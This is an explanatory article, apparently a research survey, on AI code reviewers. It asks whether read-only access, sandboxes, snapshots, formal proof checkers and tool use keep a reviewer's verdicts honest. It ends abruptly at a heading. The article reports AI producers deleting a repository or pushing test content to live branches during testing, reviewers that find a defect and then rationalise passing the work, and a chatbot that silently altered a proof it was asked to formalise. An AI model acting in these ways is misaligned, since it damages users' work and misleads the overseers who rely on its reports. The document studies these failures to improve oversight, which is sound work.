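# Whether read-only access and code execution keep an AI reviewer's verdict honest

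## What a read-only reviewer may do and what counts as an honest verdict

In AI review, one AI model inspects a piece of work, typically a change to a computer program, and passes or fails it. The work's maker, the *producer*, may be a person but is increasingly another AI model. The inspecting model is the *reviewer*, which research papers also call a judge, a critic or a verifier. The practice has spread because models write code faster than people can read it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reviewer examines every change that OpenAI's engineers propose to the company's code, and that by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day.

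In a typical review, the reviewer starts after the producer has finished its work, in a fresh context with no memory of the producer's session. It receives the task description and the change, often as a *diff*, a line-by-line list of additions and deletions. It reads the surrounding files, runs the program or its tests, and returns a *verdict* of pass or fail with its reasons. If the change fails, the producer uses those reasons to revise it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an older design in which the judge decides only from the text it is given. Text often isn't enough to tell whether a program works, and the newer kind of reviewer can check directly.

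### Reading, running and leaving the work alone

*Read-only access* is permission to read the work and run it without changing it. Products labelled read-only differ in how much of this they allow. The reviewer in JetBrains' *Code review agent* opens files and searches the project but never runs builds or tests. In the read-only mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can inspect files but needs approval before it runs a command, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation. Anthropic's documentation for its own coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example of a reviewer with tools for reading and searching files, plus Bash, a command line for running programs. That reviewer has no editing tool, but Anthropic warns that it "can still change files through Bash", because commands can overwrite files.

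Running code is seldom strictly read-only. Tests create temporary files, fill database tables, start servers and sometimes wipe a directory to get a clean start. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two producers that wrecked their own work by testing it. The task was to deploy a website from several branches of a code repository. One model deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the deployment script, and its attempt to rebuild failed. The other pushed test content to the live branches and left it there. Each model passed the same task when it wasn't prompted to do extra checking. A reviewer with the same command-line access could do the same damage.

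The easiest safeguard is to tell the reviewer to be careful. Zhang and colleagues instruct theirs never to modify, move or delete anything in the work, and to keep its throwaway test scripts in a temporary directory. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks whether an agent has completed a task on a phone or computer, is stricter. Its software accepts only commands from a fixed list of reads and rejects arguments that could inject other commands. It also compares a digest, a short fingerprint of the stored data, before and after the check. Some reads still have side effects. The command that reads the clipboard disturbs the screen, so it has to run last. The fixed list also limits what the reviewer can check, because it can combine the permitted reads but cannot run arbitrary commands.

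A reviewer that has to run arbitrary tests needs a copy instead. Claude Code can give a reviewer its own working copy of the repository. Sun and colleagues go further in their phone experiments by saving the state of the whole device when the producer stops, so that any later check can start from the same state. Tests in a copied folder, by contrast, can still write to a live database if the project's settings point to one. Copying also avoids a problem with a strict sandbox (the walled-off environment in which an agent's commands run). OpenAI notes that test runners inherit the sandbox's limits. A test that must write a temporary file can therefore fail there even when the code is correct.

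The copy protects the work from the reviewer, while a recorded snapshot fixes which version the verdict is about. The teaching slides in UT Austin's *Models should verify each other* list as a common misunderstanding the idea that read-only access makes a snapshot unnecessary. The producer can still change the files, perhaps while the reviewer is reading them. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore ties each verdict to a version of the work, a version of the verifier and a particular environment, and gives a corrected attempt a new identity.

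In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave a model a correct program and a test report, then let it revise the program or leave it alone. When the report described failures in an older, faulty version, the model broke the correct program in 34 of 135 runs. With a report on the current version, it did so in 4. The model was small by present standards, and it was revising the program rather than judging it, but a reviewer that mistakes an old failure for a current one has the same reason to reject good work.

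The "read-only" label also does not always match the reviewer's actual permissions. *ETAS* (2026), a paper on a programming language for agents, describes a "read-only" Codex review that unexpectedly generated an image outside the repository. In Claude Code, several modes of the main session override the permission mode that a user has set for the reviewer. Interactive sessions normally start in one of these modes, so the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includes checking the main session's mode as a step in setting up a reviewer.

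### What the restriction prevents

Suppose a reviewer with write access finds a broken line, fixes it and passes the work. The verdict now covers code that the reviewer wrote and nobody else has checked, but anyone who reads the verdict will conclude that the producer got it right the first time. Editing the tests is worse, because a reviewer that considers a test too strict can loosen it and then pass the work by a standard it has just invented.

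Authorship is the underlying problem in both cases. When Anthropic tried to have models build whole applications, it found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. Having a separate agent judge the work helped a good deal, though that agent still tended to be generous. A reviewer that repairs the work it judges loses some of that separation. Zhang and colleagues tell their reviewer to report problems and not repair them, because an edit destroys the thing under judgment and invalidates the verdict.

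Read-only access is useful because it prevents the reviewer from changing the work it is judging and becoming its author. It does not ensure that the verdict matches what the reviewer saw.

### Honest verdicts and correct ones

The UT Austin slides give the example of a company that sells one program to many customers. To save time, the program caches recent answers, storing each under a label, or key, that contains only the user's number. Customers A and B each have a user 7, so when B's user 7 asks for a profile, the cache can return the profile of A's user 7. A producer asked to fix the key edits the file, adds a test, runs the tests and announces that they all pass and the fix is correct. The reviewer then discovers that the key still lacks the customer's identifier.

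A *finding* is a specific defect, or specific evidence of correctness, that the reviewer discovers and states before its verdict. Sun and colleagues require each finding to name a requirement, state whether an observation supports or refutes it, and cite the check that produced the observation. Their software discards any citation that matches no check. They also separate what the reviewer observed from what the producer claimed. The reviewer can use a message that the task is complete to decide where to look, but the message cannot by itself establish that a requirement holds.

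An *honest verdict* is one that follows from the evidence the reviewer found. An *override* is a verdict that contradicts a correct finding the reviewer has already made, such as passing the change after reporting the leak. Anthropic saw an early evaluator identify real issues and then reason its way to approval. It is also an override if the reviewer establishes that the two customers' data stay separate but fails the change anyway.

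An honest verdict can still be wrong, either as a *wrong pass*, which approves work that does not meet its requirements, or as a *wrong fail*, which rejects work that does. Suppose the producer adds the customer's number to the key by writing it directly before the user's number, so that user 7 of customer 1 gets the key 17 and user 7 of customer 2 gets 27. The reviewer tries this pair, sees separate entries and passes the change. The verdict is honest because it follows from what the reviewer found, but it is wrong because user 17 of customer 1 and user 7 of customer 11 both get the key 117. A verdict can also be correct by accident without being honest, as when a reviewer misses the leak but fails the change over an imaginary typing error.

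Honesty in this sense does not depend on intentions. A reviewer that "believes" its own excuse for ignoring the leak has still returned a dishonest verdict, and the contradiction is visible whether or not a model can lie. Deliberate concealment would also count, since the definition covers evidence that the reviewer saw but left out of its report. It would be harder to catch than an override, where the finding appears in the report.

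When evidence is thin, the honest verdict depends on where the burden of proof lies. Zhang and colleagues allow a pass only when a check has shown that the requirement is met, so a fail from their reviewer may mean only that this wasn't shown. Sun and colleagues let their reviewer abstain. A reviewer that can only pass or fail the work, with no stated burden of proof, can favor either verdict without contradicting anything it found.

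### Five steps, one of them mechanical

Getting from the request to a verdict on the cache key takes five steps.

1. The reviewer chooses the requirements. The request was to stop the leak, which a careful reviewer turns into something like "two customers with the same user number never share an entry". A reviewer that writes down "the new test passes" has set itself an easier job.
2. It chooses the checks. Storing a profile for A's user 7 and then requesting B's user 7 is a good one. A check with a single customer, or with two customers and different user numbers, would succeed under the old faulty key as well and so can't tell a fix from a failure. In the UT Austin slides the producer defends its test on just this ground, that it fails against the old key.
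3. It runs the checks, and the program returns whatever it returns.
4. It interprets the output. Say that B's user receives A's profile. This may be the leak. It may also be an entry left in the cache from before the fix, or a mistake in how the reviewer set up the two customers.
5. It weighs the findings into a verdict. There may be one leak and forty passing tests, and the reviewer has to decide that the leak settles the matter.

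Read-only access acts on the third step by limiting which commands the reviewer may run and what those commands may alter. It also rules out some checks at the second step, such as adding a line to the work to print the key, though the reviewer can still do that on a scratch copy. The reviewer must still use judgment to choose the requirements and the checks, read the output, and weigh the results at the end.

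You et al. give a formal description of evidence-gathering judges that shows the same division. Let $s_t$ be all the information the reviewer has at step $t$, starting with the work and the task. A policy $\pi$ picks the next check, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, and carrying it out returns an observation, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$. A function $u$ then adds the reviewer's interpretation of the observation to the state, giving $s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$. When the checking ends at step $T$, a function $g$ turns the accumulated state into the verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$. A permission system narrows the set of actions $a_t$ and controls the side effects of $\Omega$. If a single model supplies $\pi$, $u$ and $g$, it can make mistakes in all three even when $\Omega$ works perfectly.

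Designers can take some of this judgment away from the model. Sun and colleagues compute the final verdict by a fixed rule. The verdict is success if the findings establish every mandatory requirement, failure if they refute any, and no decision otherwise. The same findings therefore always give the same verdict, but the model still writes the requirements and decides what each observation means. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a system for solving competition mathematics problems in which a proof checker determines with certainty whether the stated theorem has a valid proof. The reviewer must still notice if the producer misunderstood the problem and proved something else.

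### Persuaded by others, or by itself

The producer's summary, code comments and reported test results can mislead a reviewer because they all favor a pass. The UT Austin slides reject the idea that sharing the producer's diagnosis helps the reviewer, and recommend handing over only the change and the current code. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a set of game-programming tasks, instructs its review agent to trust no reported result and to rerun everything, because reported and measured results had disagreed more than once.

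Withholding the producer's account is not clearly better, though. Zhang and colleagues compared skeptical reviewers that saw only the task and the change with others that also saw the producer's whole session. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the producers' success rate rose by 6.9 percentage points after review without the session and by 9.5 points after review with it. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, the gains were 6.6 points without the session and 3.9 with it. These figures measure the revised work and reflect the quality of the verdicts only indirectly, but they don't support a blanket rule either way.

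The reviewer can also be persuaded by its own reading and explanation, and withholding text doesn't prevent this. In the fourth step, for example, where B's user has just received A's profile, the reviewer may reason that user numbers are probably unique across all customers in the real system, that its own test was therefore unrealistic, and that the result can be ignored. If it came up with this argument unprompted, after it had already settled on a pass, the argument is a *rationalisation*, an explanation that supports a verdict without being the reasoning that led to it. Zhang and colleagues evidently worry about something similar, since they tell their reviewer to distrust its own passes and to ask whether a wrong answer could also have survived the check. The advice is sensible, but it relies on the same reviewer that may have fooled itself.

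The first question is whether letting a reviewer read and run the work, but not change it, keeps its verdict tied to the evidence, or whether the reviewer can still argue itself into a wrong pass or a wrong fail. The second is whether such verdicts become rarer or more common with a stronger model. A stronger model should choose better checks and misread fewer outputs, which ought to make them rarer, but it should also be better at building a plausible case for a conclusion it has already reached, which could make them more common.

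## What reading and running code can settle in principle

A reviewer that notices the collision on key 117 can name the two users who share it, user 17 of customer 1 and user 7 of customer 11. Anyone who doubts the verdict can then run the program and watch one user receive the other's profile, without having to trust the reviewer's judgment. Evidence that anyone can rerun to confirm a verdict is called a *witness*. A pass on the same program has no comparable witness, because the requirement concerns every pair of users and each test covers only one pair.

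### What one bad input proves

Most requirements on a program have the form "for every input $x$, the output $f(x)$ meets condition $R$". One input that breaks the condition refutes this claim, but one that meets it doesn't show that the others do. When a task asks for a single example, one correct example is enough to prove a pass. If a producer has to find a delivery route shorter than 100 kilometres, for instance, the reviewer can confirm the answer by adding up the distances. If the producer answers that no such route exists, the reviewer can refute this with one short route but can't confirm it with any number of long ones.

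Mathematics supplied a famous witness in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, concerns maps made of polynomials, with as many outputs as inputs. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume around each point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has an inverse that also consists of polynomials. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a map in three variables that breaks this rule. With the shorthand $s = 1 + xy$ and $t = s^2 z + (3s + 1)y^2$, its three outputs are:

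$$f_1 = st, \qquad f_2 = y + 3xt, \qquad f_3 = x(2 - 3xy - x^2 z)$$

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the determinant as −2 everywhere and lists three points, $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, that the map sends to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. An inverse would have to send that point back to all three, so the map has no inverse. Checking the points by hand takes a few minutes. For the second point, $f_3$ is $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$, as it should be. Checking the determinant takes longer, but it is routine algebra.

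In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Arno van den Essen (2026) recalls that he had worked on the problem since 1985 and that it was "not at all clear" to him how Alpöge had found the example. He could still check it. Likewise, a reviewer's witness remains good evidence even if the reasoning that led to it was muddled.

A reproducible demonstration can show what a program does, but whether that behavior is a defect depends on the requirements. Suppose the reviewer demonstrates that the cache keeps returning a user's old profile for ten seconds after an edit. Anyone can rerun the demonstration, but if the customer never asked for instant updates, the reviewer would be wrong to fail the work for this. Reviewers do sometimes invent requirements.

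Rerunning also requires the same version of the program in the same environment, and even then some defects don't appear every time. For example, two requests may collide only when they arrive within a millisecond of each other, perhaps once in a thousand runs. The reviewer can report the timing and frequency, but someone who runs the program twice and sees nothing wrong has not shown that the reviewer made up the defect.

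### Why tests alone rarely prove a pass

A function that takes two 32-bit integers (whole numbers stored in 32 binary digits each) has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years, while testing every input to a function that takes one 32-bit integer would take about four seconds. Exhaustive testing is therefore practical for one such integer but not for two, even when the output depends only on the inputs. A cache is harder to test this way because what it returns also depends on everything users have stored in it.

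The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". He knew that this was a little too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he also discussed functions with finitely many inputs, which a tester can try one by one. The essay adds that someone can narrow a claim until the tests cover it, for example by promising only that a date function works within 10,000 years of today. At the speed assumed above, a reviewer could try all of those roughly 7.3 million dates in well under a second, and a pass would then prove the narrower promise as firmly as a failure would disprove it.

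Random testing gives a weaker guarantee. If $n$ randomly chosen inputs all succeed, we can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about $3/n$ of all inputs. This is reassuring for ordinary users if the random inputs resemble theirs, but it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for an input that fails. If exactly one pair of 32-bit integers triggers a defect, an hour of random tests at a billion per second has about a one in five million chance of finding it.

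A reviewer needs an argument to extend its conclusions from the inputs it tried to all the others, and it can often find one by reading the code. Suppose the producer repairs the cache key by putting a colon between the two numbers, so that the colliding keys become 1:17 and 11:7. Neither number can contain a colon, so the colon always marks where the customer's number ends, and different pairs always produce different keys. This argument covers every pair at once. Dijkstra wanted programmers to organise their programs so that people could make arguments like this despite their limited powers.

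But the argument depends on its premises. If another part of the program lets customers choose their own identifiers, including ones with colons, keys can collide again. A reviewer that reads only the function that builds the key won't notice, and one that does notice may dismiss the problem by assuming that no customer would choose such an identifier. Running code can therefore settle many fail verdicts, but most pass verdicts depend on reasoning that the reviewer can get wrong or distort.

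### A checker that cannot be argued with

One way to deal with the weakness of arguments is to write them in a programming language like Lean, so that a machine can check every step. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, a large part of Lean, the elaborator, translates what a person or a model has written into a minimal logical language, and a small part, the *kernel*, checks the result step by step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, their MIT course notes, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A confident comment beside a faulty step doesn't affect the result, because the kernel only tests whether each step follows from the rules.

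The largest demonstration so far came on November 20, 2026, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude and supplied it as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct a day later. That verdict depended very little on a reader's opinion of the argument. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who considered the proof extremely likely to be correct although no human yet understood it.

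The kernel is software too, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recommends running versions of the kernel written in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. One of these, nanoda, accepted the whole Riemann proof in 28 minutes. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked from an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Someone also rebuilt the project on an isolated machine without a network connection and got a byte-for-byte identical proof file.

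All this establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but a person must still judge whether it means what everyone takes it to mean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, points out how easy it is to write a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis, and prove it, when the statement is something else. Lean even lets an author redefine the whole numbers, so a statement can look like Fermat's Last Theorem but mean something different.

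Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because he didn't write the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already published a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of their work on Mathlib, and Mathlib's maintainers had checked the library's one-line version against the mathematics. Other people had therefore set the requirement before the proof existed, which reviewers of ordinary code changes can seldom rely on.

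Lean's developers have turned the same idea into a procedure for proofs they have reason to distrust. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trusted first writes a challenge file that contains the statement without a proof, and the producer then submits a solution. Comparator checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use, that all the configured kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The producer can't change the standard, and comparator has no discretion in applying it. Apart from bugs in the tools, the remaining risk is a mistake in the challenge file.

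#### Proving a different thing from the one in question

A correct formal proof can also lead a reviewer to approve an argument that nobody has checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The release included a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a formal proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they don't match. At one point the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five more. At another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

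The theorem itself is not in doubt. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But a reviewer judging the paper couldn't approve it based on the Lean code.

Bastounis and colleagues also give a smaller example, the claim that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. This is true, since $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factorises the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write this argument in Lean. Setting $x = 0$ exposes the mistake, because $p(0)$ is 1 and the wrong formula gives −1. The chatbot used the right factorisation without flagging the change and returned a Lean proof that compiled. A reviewer that approved the original argument because the Lean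 proof compiled would have been wrong, even though Lean checked that proof correctly.

The same gap appears in software. For the cache key, a suitable formal statement would be that

$$\text{key}(c, u) = \text{key}(c', u') \implies c = c' \text{ and } u = u'$$

for all customers $c, c'$ and users $u, u'$. A proof of this would exclude every collision, including the one on 117. It would leave open whether the whole program uses this function, and whether it stores the right profile under the key in the first place. Teaching slides from the University of Washington (2014) quote a warning by the computer scientist Donald Knuth about some code of his: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Running the program remains worthwhile after the proof, because it can reveal that someone proved the wrong thing.

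### Questioning a producer that knows more

Computer scientists have another way to support a pass, and it doesn't require the reviewer to follow an argument. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has far more power but may be lying. The standard example uses two graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. The prover claims that the graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. With 20 dots there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ relabellings, so trying them all is impractical.

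The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph was chosen. If the graphs differ by more than their labels, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they differ only in their labels, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover has to guess. A lying prover survives one round with probability one half, and 20 rounds with probability about one in a million. If the prover keeps answering correctly, the verifier has good grounds to believe that no relabelling makes the graphs match, without having tried the relabellings or read a proof.

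This works because someone found a question that a liar can't reliably answer, and nobody has such a question ready for an arbitrary code change. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies whether a verifier can learn to ask good questions when both it and the provers are neural networks. The experiments use a toy version of the graph problem and a code validation task for language models. The guarantee no longer comes from mathematics alone, because a trained verifier decides when to accept based on what it has learned instead of the fixed rule used in the graph protocol. The paper also assumes that the verifier is trusted and the provers are not. Its setting therefore includes the risk that a producer will mislead the reviewer but excludes the risk that the reviewer will mislead itself.

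### An illustrative model of stronger and weaker reviewers

Most reviewed work has no formal statement or questioning protocol, so the verdict depends on the reviewer's judgment. A small model with invented numbers illustrates why a better judge does not necessarily give better verdicts.

Take defective work first. Let $d$ be the chance that the reviewer finds the defect, and let $o$ be the chance that, having found it, the reviewer argues it away and passes the work. The reviewer gives a correct fail only if it finds the defect and then acts on it, which happens with probability $d(1-o)$. The wrong-pass rate is therefore

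$$1 - d(1 - o).$$

For correct work, let $a$ be the chance that the reviewer invents a defect or misreads something as one, and $b$ the chance that it fails the work even without a defect to point to, perhaps out of general suspicion. The wrong-fail rate is

$$a + (1-a)b.$$

A weaker reviewer might have $d = 0.60$, $o = 0.05$, $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.02$, and a stronger one $d = 0.90$, $o = 0.20$, $a = 0.04$ and $b = 0.10$. The stronger reviewer finds more and misreads less, but it is also more likely to explain away what it finds.

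| | Weaker reviewer | Stronger reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the defect | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Finds the defect, then argues it away | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| **Wrong-pass rate** | **0.43** | **0.28** |
| Invents or misreads a defect | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Fails correct work without a defect to cite | 0.018 | 0.096 |
| **Wrong-fail rate** | **0.118** | **0.136** |

The stronger reviewer does much better on defective work, even though it argues away four times as large a share of the defects it finds. Its advantage disappears only when $o$ reaches about 0.37. It does worse on correct work. It misreads less than half as often as the weaker reviewer, but its new tendency to fail work without stating a defect outweighs that improvement. The weaker reviewer therefore makes fewer mistakes overall if fewer than about 11% of the submissions are defective.

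The two reviewers also make different kinds of mistakes. Nearly all of the weaker reviewer's wrong passes are honest, because it never saw the defect. Almost two thirds of the stronger reviewer's wrong passes are overrides, in which it reports the defect and then approves anyway. Overrides are less honest by the previous section's definition, but they give someone reading the report a chance to catch the error.

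$o$ can rise without the reviewer becoming more prone to self-deception. Suppose the weaker reviewer finds only the obvious defects, which are 60% of the total, and the stronger reviewer finds these plus another 30% that are subtler. Both dismiss 5% of the obvious defects they find, and the stronger reviewer also dismisses half of the subtle ones. Its overall $o$ is then $(0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.50)/0.90 = 0.20$, the figure in the example, yet it does no worse than the weaker reviewer on any defect. Even if it dismissed every subtle defect, $o$ would only reach the break-even value of 0.37. A fair comparison of override rates therefore has to use the same defects for both reviewers, or it will penalise the stronger one for finding more.

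In the model, both $o$ and $b$ fall to zero if software fails the work whenever the reviewer has recorded a defect and passes it otherwise. The wrong-pass rate becomes 0.40 for the weaker reviewer and 0.10 for the stronger one, and the wrong-fail rates become 0.10 and 0.04, so the stronger reviewer does better on both measures. Sun and colleagues' rule for computing verdicts works roughly this way, though it also allows the reviewer to abstain. However, a reviewer under such a rule may dismiss a defect before recording it. If it decides that a leak isn't worth recording, the override becomes a missing finding, which lowers $d$ instead of raising $o$.

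The model doesn't cover work with several defects, or reviewers that fail defective work for the wrong reason. It also can't determine whether $o$ rises with ability, because that depends on how reviewers behave.

### Does skill in reasoning serve the truth or the conclusion?

Psychologists have asked much the same question about people. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning developed mainly for persuading other people and judging their attempts to persuade. On this view, people tend to look for reasons that support their own side, and someone who reasons well will find more of them. People also examine other people's arguments more critically than their own, which is a reason to have someone other than the producer do the review. But once the reviewer has formed a view, it has to examine its own arguments.

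West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, studied people's tendency to notice biases in others more readily than in themselves. Greater cognitive ability didn't reduce this blind spot and, if anything, was associated with a larger one. People without the blind spot were no better than others at avoiding the biases.

West and colleagues' result is about self-knowledge, but popular accounts have misread it as showing that clever people are more biased. As a commenter pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, West and colleagues state that most cognitive biases get weaker as ability rises. Their result gives some reason to doubt a reviewer that reports having checked itself for bias and found none, but it is not evidence that able people argue away more of what they find.

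An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), comes closer to an override. They showed some people a table of results for a skin cream and others a table for a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and asked whether the treatment had worked. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream. On the handgun ban, the same skill went with a wider gap between political camps, as though people used it mainly when they disliked the obvious reading of the table. However, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample, so it remains unclear, even in people, whether skill increases this kind of bias.

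Something similar may happen in language models. They learn from human writing, which includes a lot of one-sided argument, and part of their training may reward answers that people find convincing. They also write their reports one piece at a time, basing each piece on what came before. If a reviewer writes early on that the change looks fine, it produces the rest of the report based partly on that sentence.

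But the comparison is loose. Kahan's participants had political loyalties, while a model has no obvious stake in a cache key. Models of different strength also differ in how developers trained them, in ways that two people with different test scores do not. A developer can train a reviewer on work with known defects and reward only correct verdicts, which could lower $o$ while raising $d$. A study of people therefore can't establish the value of $o$ for a model. More direct evidence comes from experiments that give a reviewer a misleading hint and record whether a correct verdict stays correct.

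## Tests of whether tools make verdicts more accurate

A hint can make a verdict wrong only if the reviewer would otherwise have been right. A reviewer that can open the files and run the program should be right more often than one that has only the producer's text, and several groups have measured the difference.

### Evidence missing from the text

You et al. describe the older kind of reviewer as a function, $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, that turns only the work $x$ and the supplied context $C$ into a verdict. The cache key with a colon, for instance, is safe at a company where identifiers are always numbers but not at one where customers can put colons in them. The diff and the producer's report may be identical at both companies, so a reviewer that sees only those must give the same verdict for both and will be wrong about one, however capable it is. If 30% of companies are of the second kind,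 no such reviewer can get its error rate below 30%. A reviewer that can search the repository can tell the two cases apart by looking up where the identifiers come from.

You et al. also mention gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, such as whether a stated drug dosage matches current prescribing information. In code review, the problem is more often that the reviewer can't see other files, the contents of a database, or what happens when the program runs.

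Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave reviewers with tools their usual name in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They wrote 55 AI-development tasks with a total of 365 requirements and had three coding agents attempt them. Three experts then judged whether the results met each requirement, first separately and then together until they agreed, which took 86.5 hours in all. The AI reviewer maps the project's files, finds and reads the one that a requirement refers to, and decides whether the requirement is met without running the program.

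When judging the work of one producer, OpenHands, a text-only reviewer agreed with the experts' consensus on 60.4% of requirements, while the reviewer with file access agreed on 90.4%, slightly more than the best of the three experts working alone. Zhuge and colleagues also added the reviewer's parts one at a time. Agreement was 65.0% with only the part that decides, 76.0% with a map of the project added, 82.2% once the reviewer could read files, and 90.4% once it could pick out the relevant ones.

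However, agreement rates can make a reviewer look more accurate than it is. Another producer, MetaGPT, met only 22% of the requirements, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts 78% of the time. On MetaGPT's work, the text-only reviewer already reached 84.2% agreement, and file access added only four points.

Giving the reviewer a memory of its earlier verdicts made later ones worse, because a mistake in one verdict led to mistakes in the next. Zhuge and colleagues had expected the memory to help, and they left it out of the final design.

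### OpenAI's measurements of its own reviewer

In December 2025 Trębacz and colleagues reported a comparison closer to everyday code review. They had GPT-5 review recent changes to popular open-source projects, giving it either the diff alone or access to the whole repository and the ability to run code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced software engineers rated each review comment for correctness and importance. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and execution it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and a version trained specifically for review did better still. OpenAI was measuring a product it sells, and because GPT-5 got repository access and execution together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

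The trained reviewer doesn't report everything it suspects. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make the comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where the costs are those of the defect, of checking the comment, and of being misled by it. Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a defect that would cost an hour is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. A comment that would save only 5 minutes is never worth making, even if it is certainly correct. This makes sense for a tool that people can switch off, and OpenAI accepts that the reviewer finds somewhat fewer defects as a result. But it means that a review without comments may come from a reviewer that had doubts and kept them to itself.

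Trębacz and colleagues then varied how much computation the reviewer could use. They collected defects that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and measured the new reviewer's *recall*, the share of these defects it also found. Even with a small fraction of the computation the producer had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious defects. More computation mainly reduced false alarms. This supports the old intuition that finding a fault in a piece of work takes less effort than producing it.

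As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex itself than on code written by people. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, but the defects in that code could also be harder to spot. The test can't measure the full extent of any shared blind spot, because it includes only defects that an earlier reviewer had already caught.

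In daily use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote on its own. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. OpenAI takes the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on its own model's code. These rates are only a rough guide to accuracy, since an author may act on a mistaken comment (often with Codex making the edit) or ignore a correct one. They also leave out the 64% of Codex's changes that drew no comment, which would include any flawed changes the reviewer missed entirely. OpenAI says it has seen fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but gives no number. It warns that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and recommends using the reviewer to supplement human review.

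### Looking things up and being handed more text

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, gives a reason to doubt that the reviewer with repository access did better simply because it had more to read. He tested eight models on 350 code changes that human reviewers had already discussed. Given the diff and a short summary, the models raised between 15% and 31% of the problems that the people had raised. When Kumar added surrounding code and information about the tests to the prompt, all eight did worse, although the longest prompt was only about a quarter longer than the shortest. The models couldn't look anything up, so they had only what he had selected. *AACR-Bench* (2026) examines errors by reviewers that receive automatically retrieved code, finds that the retrieved passages often have nothing to do with the problem, and favors reviewers that search for what they need.

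Tools also matter less when the text already contains most of the evidence. You et al. compared several reviewers on JudgeBench, where reviewers pick the correct one of two written answers. The best reviewer with tools or other added checks scored 66.7%, and the best without them scored 67.7%. The two used different models and training, so a one-point difference means little, but there was no gain close to the 30 points seen on OpenHands' work.

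### The same model with and without tools

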